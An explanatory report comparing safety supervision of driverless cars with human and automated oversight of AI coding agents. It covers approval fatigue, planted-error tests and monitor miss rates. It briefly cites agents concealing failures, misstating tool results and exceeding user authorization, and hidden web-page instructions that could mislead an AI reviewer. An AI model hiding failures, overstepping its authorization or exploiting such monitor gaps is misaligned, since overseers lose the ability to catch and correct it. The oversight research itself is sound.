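Waymo's own analysis covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver, through June 2026. Waymo calculates that its cars had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. The second figure implies about 3 such crashes, compared with about 58 for human drivers. Tesla's statistics for its Level 2 features reflect the combined performance of the car and an attentive driver, but nobody in Waymo's cars was ready to take over during these miles.

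Waymo had to make some debatable choices. Police never hear about many minor injury crashes between human drivers, so Waymo assumed that 32% go unreported and raised the human rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%, instead of 82%. Waymo reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes, since a car has limited ability to avoid being hit from behind.

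Some independent support comes from an IIHS analysis of about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024, reported in Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026). IIHS found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, although Waymo did worse than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own figures show 84% fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two analyses cover different years and kinds of crash, so they don't necessarily conflict.

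Deaths are so rare that even 271 million miles of driving is too little to determine how often Waymo's cars kill people. The comparison with human drivers also covers only the kinds of roads in Waymo's benchmark, which excludes freeways.

### The 2026 freeway suspension

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo reported that six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix, one on April 11, 2026, and five on April 19. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. According to Waymo, the software had either failed to recognize the zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

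Waymo restricted freeway driving, recalled 3,871 automated driving systems and updated their software. It also made remote assistants better able to help a car that had entered a construction zone. It began restoring freeway service on June 25.

The update didn't solve the problem. EconoTimes' *Waymo Pauses Commercial Freeway Rides After California DMV Restriction* (2026) reports that three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame on November 5, and that another seemed to try to pass police vehicles holding back traffic on Highway 280 the next day. The California DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), the DMV called the cars an imminent hazard because the incursions had continued despite the earlier restriction and fixes.

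Waymo then paused freeway rides elsewhere too. It had offered them in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). As of November 18, neither Waymo nor the DMV had set a date for the rides to resume.

Waymo said that the recent incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries. Such incidents could therefore happen every day without affecting its crash statistics until a car hit a road worker. This doesn't undermine Waymo's record on city streets, but it shows why a developer needs to count dangerous behavior as well as crashes, and can't assume that a good record on one kind of road will carry over to another.

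The incidents also show that driverless cars can fail together. Seven of them made a similar mistake on the same day. Every car in a fleet may run the same software, whereas inattentive human drivers make different mistakes at different times.

EconoTimes also reports that Waymo is still testing with trained specialists on board. The case that this testing is safe again relies partly on their attention, at least until the software can handle a row of traffic cones.

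### Tesla's safety monitors and the Cybercab

Tesla removed staff from its robotaxis in stages. When it opened its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee called a safety monitor sat in the front passenger seat of each Model Y. The monitor could make the car stop but had no steering wheel or pedals within easy reach. This made the monitor a weaker backup than an ordinary safety driver, because the monitor couldn't steer around a cyclist, and stopping suddenly in traffic can be dangerous too. In January 2026, Tesla began offering some rides with no monitor in the car.

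On September 3, 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin. These cars have no permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. NHTSA opened an inquiry the same day, described in its *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). Carmakers in the United States certify their own vehicles, and the agency wants to know how Tesla concluded that the Cybercab meets federal safety standards, including whether it decided that some standards did not apply to the car.

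*Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Tesla answered NHTSA's 21 questions, but that the public version of its response contains no information. Companies can have legitimate reasons to keep technical data confidential, and the agency may be satisfied with what it received, but outsiders can't check the answers.

NHTSA is separately considering a petition that accuses Tesla's robotaxis of speeding in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists three videos as evidence and reports no crashes. The agency has not yet decided whether to investigate.

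The Cybercab also makes it harder for Tesla to go back to using safety drivers. If Waymo's software does badly on freeways, Waymo can put a specialist back behind the wheel, but Tesla would first have to fit a Cybercab with temporary controls.

### Evidence in place of a person

When a company removes the supervisor, it must assume in its safety argument that only automatic safeguards or other road users will catch the car's failures. If a safety driver had missed only 1% of those failures, the car would have to fail a hundred times less often to be as safe without the driver.

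The company can't demonstrate this from a good record with safety drivers alone, because the drivers may have prevented the crashes. It has to examine each takeover and estimate what the car would have done by itself, as Waymo did in 2020. Those estimates depend on the simulation, including its assumptions about how other road users would have reacted.

Driverless miles are better evidence, but showing that a car is safe takes a lot of them. Waymo estimates that human drivers in its cities have 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, or about one every 265,000 miles. Most people could therefore complete California's 50,000-mile minimum without an injury crash. A company would need about 800,000 miles without one to be 95% confident of doing better than those drivers. For serious injuries, it would need about 14 million.

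A company that hasn't yet driven that far has to rely on other evidence, such as tests of how the car detects its own faults and reaches a safe stop. It also has to define where and when the car may drive, and show that the car stays within those limits. Those limits have to account for temporary changes that aren't on any map, such as the construction zones.

A driverless fleet also needs a way to find failures after the cars enter service. A safety driver can report that a car did something odd, but a passenger may not notice or bother to report it. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* describes a Waymo car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus in September 2025 and then drove on before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Waymo found the incident through its own monitoring and later recalled the software.

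## How people supervise AI agents

Waymo tested its cars with trained drivers for years before it let them carry passengers without one, but a programmer can stop supervising a coding agent by changing a setting. A quarter of interactive sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start with permission prompts turned off, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

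Companies that sell agents can count the actions their users approve, refuse and interrupt, but they know much less about how many of the agent's mistakes those users catch.

### Approvals and interruptions

Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked all users for approval before running a command or changing a file. Users approved 97% of these requests, but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. About half of command-line users had also written a rule that approves some commands automatically, and many of these rules were broad enough to cover nearly anything.

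Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares new and experienced users. A turn here is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops:

| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent needs no approvals | About 20% (under 50 sessions of experience) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

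Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to letting the agent run and stepping in when something goes wrong, which the company calls a form of active monitoring. This is probably true of some users, but the rise in interruptions is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every step can redirect the agent by refusing a request, so interruptions would tend to rise after a switch to automatic approval even if the user paid no more attention. People also interrupt for reasons unrelated to safety. The most common reason was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context (32%), but in 17% of cases the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to carry on alone.

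Counts of interruptions, like counts of disengagements in road tests, include only the problems that someone noticed. People who reach 750 sessions may have been unusually keen on automation from the start.

People seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among developers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks, but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic used Claude to classify these actions, and it can't see later reviews in a customer's own systems. Approving every step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows. The agent partly compensates by asking for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Sheridan and Hennessy wanted this kind of alert from machines, but an agent can only ask about uncertainty it recognizes.

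Users keep more control over what to do than over how to do it. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions but only 20% of the execution decisions. Each instruction led to around 10 actions on average. For users who seemed to be experts in the task, it led to 12 actions and 3,200 words of output, compared with five actions and 600 words for novices. The users best able to judge the agent's work therefore also have the most to review after each instruction.

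Expertise appears to help when things go wrong. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of those with expert users still ended in a success that Anthropic could verify, compared with 4% of those with novices. However, Claude rated both expertise and outcome from transcripts, and finishing a task doesn't show that the user would notice if the agent were about to delete the wrong folder.

### What a 97% approval rate means

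Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and by August the figure was 97%. The rate could have risen because approval fatigue made users more careless, because the agent improved, or because users were seeing different requests.

An approval rate is hard to interpret without knowing which requests deserved approval. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful and 20 are pointless. A careful user refuses those 30 and approves 97%. A user who refuses 30 requests at random also approves 97%, but will most likely let all 10 harmful ones through.

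Users reject 39% of plans, which shows that they are willing to refuse, but not whether they review commands carefully. People can reasonably reject a plan because they want a different design, whereas they seldom have much reason to object to a command that runs the tests. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve requests reflexively, though it accepts that most requests are probably safe and routine.

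A company would get much better evidence by planting requests it knows to be harmful and measuring how many the user catches. Mitchell and colleagues recommend this, and suggest that missing one could prompt a break or retraining. They would also track review time. If people approve requests faster and faster without refusing more of them, or spend no longer on a complicated request than on a simple one, they may have stopped reading. Speed alone is weak evidence of this, because a user may need only a second to recognize a familiar command.

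A company should also count how often people refuse harmless requests, since a user who refuses everything will catch every planted error. The planted errors also need to be ones that reasonable reviewers would reject. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, had a language model play three reviewers with different attitudes to risk and label the same 125 agent actions. The "pragmatic" reviewer labeled 87 of them safe and the "cautious" one only 45. Real people may disagree more or less than that. A company can avoid such disagreements by planting only blatant errors, but the results will then probably overstate how well its users catch subtle ones.

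Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such tests are workplace surveillance, since they record how carefully employees review an agent's work, and that employers could use the data to judge performance. Employees might then learn to score well without supervising any better.

### Experiments with planted errors

Anthropic ran such a test with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked with the agent in an environment set up for the study. Partway through each session, the experimenters replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw the command early in a session caught it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more requests.

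This looks like approval fatigue, but the experiment can't separate the effect of time from that of experience, since testers who had worked longer had also seen more harmless requests. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the result compares different people rather than tracking the same people over time. Anthropic also does not say whether it randomized when the command appeared. If it didn't, the testers who had already handled 50 requests might have included more people who click quickly.

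The 13.6% figure is probably a poor estimate of how often people working on their own projects would catch dangerous commands. The testers had nothing of their own to lose, though they knew that someone was evaluating them. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions. Even so, users who caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers would still miss more than half.

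Auto mode blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers caught 6 of the 116 that it let through. They would have caught about 16 if their errors had been unrelated to the software's. Some commands were apparently hard for both to recognize, much as low sun can blind a driver and a camera together. Adding these testers to the automatic check would have raised the detection rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. A person who saw fewer requests might have caught more of the commands that auto mode missed, because they could have given each request more attention.

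Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so they may have used the two modes for different kinds of work.

A smaller experiment examined finished code instead of commands. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six short programming tasks and a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the supplied checks in two, and had a silent defect in the other two. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the requirements. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results (39%).

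In 65 of the 71 cases where participants missed a defect, they had done at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but often that check could not have exposed the defect. For example, one program was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but didn't realize what it meant. They resemble the drivers in Volvo's experiments who saw the obstacle and failed to act.

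Participants were also poor judges of their own success. When they missed a silent defect, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of cases. Gaze and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish caught defects from missed ones either, so a camera like Ford's would be of little use for supervising programmers. Time was a better indicator. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, although some of the extra time presumably went into fixing it.

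Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Visible failures may briefly make people more careful. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one task correctly in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the finding as suggestive.

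Participants' detection rate rose from 28% in the first half of the experiment to 51% in the second, whereas the rate among Anthropic's testers was lower later in a session. Feedback probably explains part of the difference. The programmers saw their results halfway through, and some learned that code they had trusted was wrong. Anthropic's testers saw a long run of harmless requests and had no reason to become suspicious. Practice with the tasks may also have helped the programmers.

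Very few controlled experiments appear to have measured how well people detect agents' errors as supervision goes on. These two cover single sessions, so they provide no evidence about someone who has approved an agent's requests every working day for six months.

### When asking more often lowers safety

If each request uses up some of the user's attention, asking about more actions could let more harmful ones through. Turan explores this with a mathematical model. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until they reach their capacity, C. After that, their reliability falls by two percentage points with each further request, until it reaches a floor of 20%:

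reliability after n requests = the larger of 20% and 100% − 2% × (n − C), for n above C

Suppose that C is 25 and that an agent takes 100 actions, 10 of them harmful and evenly spread. The person can review all 100, or only the 40 that an automatic filter selects. The formula gives these results:

| What the person reviews | Harmful actions among them | Harmful actions caught |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 actions | 10 | 5.6 |
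| 40 chosen by a good filter | 9 | 8.5 |
| 40 chosen at random | 4 | 3.8 |

With the good filter, one harmful action never reaches the person, but the person is alert enough to catch most of the others. The random filter is worse than no filter. Asking the person less often helps only if the filter is reasonably good at identifying harmless actions.

Turan applied the model to the 125 labeled actions, filtering them by risk scores from simple rules and a language model. With a capacity of 25, the person let 57% of the dangerous actions through when reviewing everything. The best setting sent 64% of actions to the person and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. Both miss rates are high partly because Turan deliberately chose many difficult cases.

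Turan's result comes from a model, which Turan did not test on human reviewers. Turan stresses that the result depends on assuming that people tire in a particular way. The model also leaves out breaks, although Mackworth's participants recovered completely after half an hour off. Anthropic's experiment gives the general idea some support, since detection was lower after many requests. But its testers' detection rate started at about 17%, whereas in the model a fresh reviewer is perfectly reliable.

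Companies are already trying to ask users for approval less often. Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in agent, says only about 7% of chats in its automatic-review mode interrupt the user even once. In August, Anthropic began making auto mode the default in Claude Code, starting with its individual and team plans.

The filters make mistakes too. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorized, auto mode's check missed 17%. Anthropic says auto mode is a substantial improvement for people who had turned approvals off, but arguably a step backward for those who had been reading every request carefully. It advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes themselves. That is sensible if there are only a few such changes, but someone who reviews hundreds a day may be no more alert than Anthropic's testers.

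### Deliberate and accidental lapses

People check less for reasons other than fatigue, and some of those reasons are good. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its output without evaluating it carefully.

The interviewees adjusted their checking to the stakes, the time available, their interest in the task and their confidence in the AI. One would not use its output directly for high-value work but accepted it more readily when little depended on the result. This is often reasonable, because reading every line of a script that will run once and then be deleted may take up all the time the agent saved.

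Other lapses were less deliberate. One interviewee described checking the system's work at first, then handing the job over once it seemed to be doing well, which is how automation complacency typically starts. Another said that when busy they might not notice they had stopped thinking about the output. A third became more careful only after the AI cited an article that didn't exist. Several people described staying active without evaluating anything, such as repeatedly telling the agent that something hadn't worked and asking for a fix.

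The same person could make a sensible choice in one situation and gradually become careless in another, and the two can look the same to an observer. For example, a short prompt might come from an expert who knows exactly what to ask for or from someone who has stopped caring.

The interviews can't show how common these lapses are, since the interviewers asked for examples of them and relied on people's memories. But the interviews do suggest that telling users to check everything is unrealistic. It would help more to tell them when the evidence they see is weak, for example by listing the requirements that a set of passing tests doesn't cover. Dissanayake and colleagues propose something similar but haven't tested it.

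### What a supervisor needs

Even a diligent user may be unable to supervise an agent properly. Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, identify four components of effective oversight:

- **Knowledge:** the user understands what the agent can do and how it tends to fail.
- **Observation:** the user can see and interpret what it is doing, including its intermediate steps.
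- **Control:** the user can direct it, for example by limiting which files it may open.
- **Intervention:** the user can stop it or correct its mistakes in time.

Intervention depends on the other three, because a pause button is of little use to someone who can't tell when to press it. Passi and Singh found that companies building agents tend to concentrate on intervention, and sometimes control, because adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent has done.

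One example comes from fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests agents on ordinary research tasks. An agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group. Instead, it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly's speed happened to be close to the group's average, so the answer fell within the accepted range. The researchers discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps. Someone who checked only the result would have approved a method that could easily give a wrong answer next time.

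Showing the user everything is not a solution. In another study that Passi and Singh describe, five cooperating agents answered a trivia question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The agents exchanged 90 messages, producing a 7,230-word log that few people would read to check one answer.

A well-chosen cue can be more useful, but it can still miss errors. When an agent had to work out when a fly's legs were on the ground, the lead researcher first looked at a graph of two leg positions. A walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so lines that don't alternate reveal a mistake. But the graph would still look right if the agent had shifted every label by one video frame. That error is easy to make when moving data between programming languages that start counting at zero and those that start at one, and only someone who knew about it would think to look for it.

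The fieldwork shows how supervision can fail, but it doesn't measure how much the four components improve detection. The components also don't guarantee detection. Most of Anthropic's testers approved the dangerous command, even though they could read it and had a button to refuse it. A supervisor with the means to catch an error also has to be paying attention when it appears.

### Whether agents make their supervisors worse

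Mitchell and colleagues argue that current agents cause a deeper problem than lapses of attention by wearing down the abilities that supervisors need. They write that "oversight degrades the overseer" because people who delegate their work get less practice at it, come to trust the agent more and gradually lose the skill to notice its mistakes.

They also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers may use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired users approve whatever looks polished, training could favor agents that write confident summaries and easy-to-skim plans, which would make careful supervision even harder.

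Their case combines research on agents with older work on automation and research on other AI systems:

| Claim | Evidence from agents | Evidence from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| People stop examining the work | Experienced developers assume an agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes the tests | Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong |
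| People lose skills | Developers' own accounts of boredom and of feeling distant from the code | Bainbridge's work on industrial operators; studies of people using other AI tools, including brain recordings during essay writing |
| Training on approvals makes supervision harder | Tests in which agents concealed their failures | Research showing that people prefer chatbots that agree with them |

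The evidence from agents is strongest for the first claim. It shows that people take shortcuts, some of them reasonable, but not that they have become less able to supervise. To establish that, researchers would have to test how well the same people catch errors before and after months of working with agents. Nobody appears to have done so, and the feedback loop is still a hypothesis. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who often delegated work to agents caught about as many defects as those who seldom did. That is mild evidence against a large effect, but the sample was small, and the people who delegated often may have started out more skilled.

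One of the three objections Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent takes actions that the user must authorize while keeping track of a long plan. They also think agents are changing too fast for people to keep up. Some programmers did improve after seeing their results, which suggests that people can adapt when they get feedback. But in ordinary work, a user who misses a silent defect may not learn of it for months.

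Mitchell and colleagues partly accept the objection that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but they point out that explanations can be wrong and can make people trust a system too much. Better logs also won't help a reviewer who is exhausted or lacks the expertise to understand them.

The last objection is that agents will eventually be so well aligned with what people want that nobody will need to supervise them. Mitchell and colleagues reply that such alignment relies on advances nobody has yet demonstrated. They add that training agents on human preferences won't achieve it by itself, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers to ones that would make them think harder.

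They recommend that organizations give supervisors regular breaks, rotate them between tasks and have them do some of the work without AI to keep up their skills. They also recommend that the person who approves an agent's output not be the person who benefits from it. A programmer who wants a bug fixed by lunchtime has a reason to approve the agent's request, and a colleague without that deadline may read it more carefully. Most of these ideas come from other fields, and there is little evidence yet on how many more agent errors they would help people catch.

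## Which lessons from driving apply to AI agents

Several writers on AI agents borrow from driving, mostly by copying its levels of automation. *Agentic Software Engineering* (2025) pairs stages of AI-assisted programming with SAE International's levels. It puts autocomplete at Level 1, with cruise control, and a tool that turns a description into a complete block of code at Level 2, where a driver has to supervise constantly. Willison (2026) describes a similar scale by Dan Shapiro, which runs from "spicy autocomplete" to the "dark factory", named after plants that need no lights because nobody works there. Partway along that scale, AI writes most of the code and the programmer becomes a full-time reviewer.

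These scales are handy for describing who does what, but like SAE International's levels, they don't show whether anyone is actually watching.

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) draws a broader lesson from the levels. It argues that the car industry asks how much autonomy suits a given driving context, rather than whether cars should be autonomous, and that companies should choose the oversight of AI-written code in the same way. Reviewing all the code would use up the time that agents save, while reviewing none would leave a regulated business with no evidence that anyone had checked it. The advice is sensible, but the car industry is less settled than the paper makes it sound. Google decided that ordinary customers shouldn't supervise its cars even on freeways, while Tesla and Ford went on to sell systems that rely on customers to do so.

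*Toward Safe and Responsible AI Agents* (2026) proposes that agents, like self-driving cars, go through a period of human supervision before they work independently in high-stakes settings. This assumes that people will supervise well, which the safety driver in the Tempe crash did not do.

Agent developers can learn more from the record of how supervision failed in automated driving than from the levels of driving automation. How much of that record applies to agents depends on how supervising an agent differs from supervising a car.

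### What makes an agent easier to supervise

An agent can often stop before running a command, and usually nothing gets worse while the programmer reads the command, looks something up or asks a colleague. A driver doesn't have that time because the car keeps moving.

Waiting doesn't help if the agent runs without stopping, or if it is working on something that changes by itself, such as a failing server. Stopping can also do harm. An agent that stops after moving half the customer records to a new database may leave both databases unusable, so it needs a safe stopping point, much as a driverless car does. *Relational Archetypes* (2026), which compares how people interact with automated vehicles and with agents, notes that developers currently design the vehicles to be defensive. A defensive agent would stop and ask whenever it recognized that it was unsure.

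People can also undo many of an agent's actions. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly recommends methods that databases already use, including a log that records each operation before it happens, old versions that nothing can overwrite, and read-only backups. Someone has to set these up beforehand, and Vanlightly warns that without them it may be impossible to undo what the agent did.

When an agent's action can be undone, the supervisor has a second chance to catch a mistake. Suppose a reviewer misses 40% of harmful actions, but a later check finds half of those in time to reverse them. Then only 20% of the harmful actions cause lasting harm. But a backup can't recall an email or make a leaked password secret again, and a month-old mistake can be hard to remove if other work now depends on it. In *AI Code Is Self-Driving?*, the programmer tonyh2021 (2026) observes that people who wouldn't close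 their eyes in a self-driving car are relaxed about AI-written code because a failure feels like "no big deal", and considers that feeling the problem.

Logs also let an expert review the work later, without a deadline. This works well for finding common mistakes but poorly for finding rare ones. If one action in 10,000 is harmful and the expert examines 50 random actions a day, it will take 200 days on average to reach the first harmful one.

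### What makes an agent harder to supervise

Nearly every driver knows that a car shouldn't hit a truck, but an agent's supervisor may not know whether a change to a database is safe. Mitchell and colleagues report that even experts rely too heavily on AI when the work is slightly outside their field, such as when an experienced developer uses an agent to write code in an unfamiliar language.

Supervisors may also lose their expertise. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them, and who may eventually stop noticing strategic omissions. Uber launched a robotaxi service in London on September 3, 2026, with 15 cars and a safety driver in each, and Bangor University's *human safety drivers in uber robotaxis could lose skills* similarly warns that people who only observe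 may get worse at driving. Both are predictions, but they fit what Bainbridge saw in industrial operators.

A programmer may never understand the agent's work. The engineer Austin Brown calls this "comprehension debt", according to AAIF's *code is cheap proof is the bottleneck*. An engineer can now ship in two hours what used to take two days, but may not understand it well enough to fix it when it breaks.

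One person may also supervise many agents. If each of six agents asks for approval ten times an hour, their supervisor gets a request every minute, on average, and has to remember what each agent was doing. This job is more like that of Waymo's remote assistants than that of a safety driver. The remote assistants received too many requests at once during the San Francisco power failure. A safety driver can also stop the car. But when agents from different companies interact, no single company can control the whole system, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026).

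Agents also act faster than people can read. A company could slow its agents down, as Uber slowed its test cars to 25 mph, but that would remove much of the reason for using them.

The most important difference may be that a driver can see the road directly, while an agent's supervisor often depends on the agent's own account. The safety driver in Tempe could have seen the pedestrian by looking up, whatever the software had detected. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that an agent's written reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions, that its reports may conceal failures, and that it may misstate what a tool returned. Relying on such an account is like driving with a screen in place of the windshield that shows only what the software detects, so a pedestrian it missed would not appear. An agent's supervisor needs a source of information independent of the agent, such as a record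 of changed files from the operating system.

### Measure supervision instead of assuming it

Uber seldom checked whether its operators were watching the road, and Tesla's attention check passed drivers who then hit obstacles in plain view. These failures are relevant to AI agents whenever a company relies on a person's review to make an agent acceptably safe. An agent that can only change a disposable copy of some files is an exception, because its safety doesn't depend on the reviewer.

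Where the condition holds, this lesson applies fully to AI agents, and it is easier to follow with them. A company can show a reviewer an imitation of a dangerous command without endangering anyone, whereas AVSC rules out deliberately triggering failures on public roads to evaluate drivers.

The measurement has to capture more than the reviewer's presence. Ford's software accepted a glance of 0.2 seconds as attention to the road, and a company would make a similar mistake if it counted every click on "approve" as a review. The World Economic Forum article recommends that rules on human oversight require a demonstrated ability to override the system. It notes that European regulators already reject token reviews under the EU's data protection law, which restricts fully automated decisions about people. The reviewer must have the authority to overrule the machine and the knowledge to weigh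 the relevant data. That standard is better than presence alone, but a reviewer could meet it and still miss most errors, so a company also needs to know how many errors the reviewer catches.

A result from one workplace may not hold in another. CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias* compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organizations can use the same technology very differently, depending on their training, procedures and doctrine. A hospital therefore can't assume that its staff will catch as many of an agent's errors as the developer's testers did.

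### Expect monitoring to weaken as reliability rises

In experiments and on the road, people who had watched automation work smoothly often failed to respond when it went wrong. DSHR (2026), a technology blog, quotes Raffi Krikorian, who ran Uber's self-driving division for two years. His team trained drivers to intervene, but he later crashed in his own Tesla while using Full Self-Driving (FSD). A single crash with an uncertain cause is weak evidence, but it suggests that knowing about the problem may not prevent it.

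The lesson applies only when the supervisor watches a long series of nearly always harmless actions and gets little feedback about misses. Someone who approves hundreds of routine commands a day meets this condition, but someone who decides on three large payments a week probably doesn't. The evidence from agents is thin and mixed. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions, but the programmers tested by Dissanayake and colleagues improved after seeing their own results. Companies should therefore expect some decline in how well people do routine approval work, but they can't estimate its size from driving research.

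Even a moderate decline can matter a lot because companies tend to give a better agent more to do. In a hypothetical example, an agent starts with 200 actions a day, of which 1 in 2,000 is harmful, and its reviewer misses 5% of the harmful ones. The agent then improves until only 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, and the company lets it take 2,000 actions a day.

| | Actions per day | Harmful actions | Share missed | Average time between harms |
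|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early agent | 200 | 1 in 2,000 | 5% | 200 days |
| Later agent, reviewer as good as before | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 100 days |
| Later agent, reviewer misses more | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 40% | 12.5 days |
| Later agent, no reviewer | 2,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 5 days |

The early agent takes 0.1 harmful actions a day, and the reviewer misses 5% of them, so there are 0.005 harms a day, or one every 200 days. The later agent takes 0.2 harmful actions a day. If the reviewer now misses 40%, there are 0.08 harms a day, or one every 12.5 days.

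The agent is five times more reliable, yet harm occurs 16 times as often, because the agent takes ten times as many actions and the reviewer misses eight times as large a share of the harmful ones. Some of that increase comes from the agent doing more useful work, but the risk per action has also risen, from one harm in 40,000 actions to one in 25,000. The later agent with a reviewer is hardly safer than the early agent would have been with no reviewer at all, when it would have caused harm every 10 days.

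The 40% is invented, but there is reason to expect some increase because the reviewer has less time for each action. A person who spends eight hours only reviewing has 144 seconds per action for 200 actions, and about 14 seconds per action for 2,000.

To get back to one harm every 200 days, the reviewer would have to miss only 2.5% of harmful actions, half the original share, while working ten times as fast. If the reviewer still missed 40%, the agent's rate of harmful actions would have to fall another 16-fold, to one in 160,000. Good backups could be cheaper. If the company could fully reverse nine out of ten harms, lasting harm would occur once every 125 days.

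### Keep automatic safeguards on when a person is present

Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking in Tempe and relied on an operator who wasn't looking at the road. The lesson, that automatic safeguards should stay on even when a person is supervising, applies to agents if a safeguard can stop some harmful actions the person would miss without blocking so much good work that people turn it off. Many safeguards for agents meet this condition, though some are less independent of the agent than Volvo's braking system was of Uber's software.

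The most independent safeguards are ordinary access limits. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's language model from its harness, the software that turns the model's output into actions. A rule in the harness can block every command that deletes customer records, whatever justification the model generates. But such a rule can't prevent unwise use of a permitted action. An agent allowed to issue refunds could still refund the wrong customer.

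An automated reviewer, usually a second AI model, can attempt that judgment. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) explains that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. Automated safeguards resemble automatic emergency braking (AEB), while human review resembles a collision warning, which still depends on someone responding.

The software company Datadog uses a deliberately narrow automated code reviewer, according to AAIF. Nearly 10,000 proposed code changes move through the company each week, and human reviewers can't catch every one that might cause an outage. The automated reviewer looks for reliability risks, verifies each concern and identifies the exact line responsible, leaving questions of style for later. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) is similarly narrow, since it reacts to imminent collisions and not to untidy lane changes. A reviewer that raises fewer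 trivial objections should be easier to take seriously, but it will also miss problems outside its remit, such as a billing error that doesn't cause an outage.

AEB measures the distance to an obstacle itself, whereas an automated reviewer often reads the same text as the agent, so the same thing can mislead both. For example, hidden instructions on a web page might tell any AI model to treat a password request as legitimate. Two models trained on similar data may also share a false belief, such as that an outdated command is still safe. If the reviewer reads only the agent's summary, it will miss whatever the summary leaves out.

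Adding a person to an automated reviewer helps less when both tend to miss the same actions. Suppose the later agent gets a reviewer that blocks 90% of its harmful actions, so that harm occurs every 50 days with no person checking. If a person still catches 60% of the rest, harm occurs every 125 days. But the actions that get past the reviewer are probably harder to catch than average. Anthropic's testers caught only about 5% of the dangerous commands that its automatic check let through, and at that rate harm would occur every 53 days. A company should therefore test the person and the reviewer together on the same planted actions, instead of multiplying their separate miss rates.

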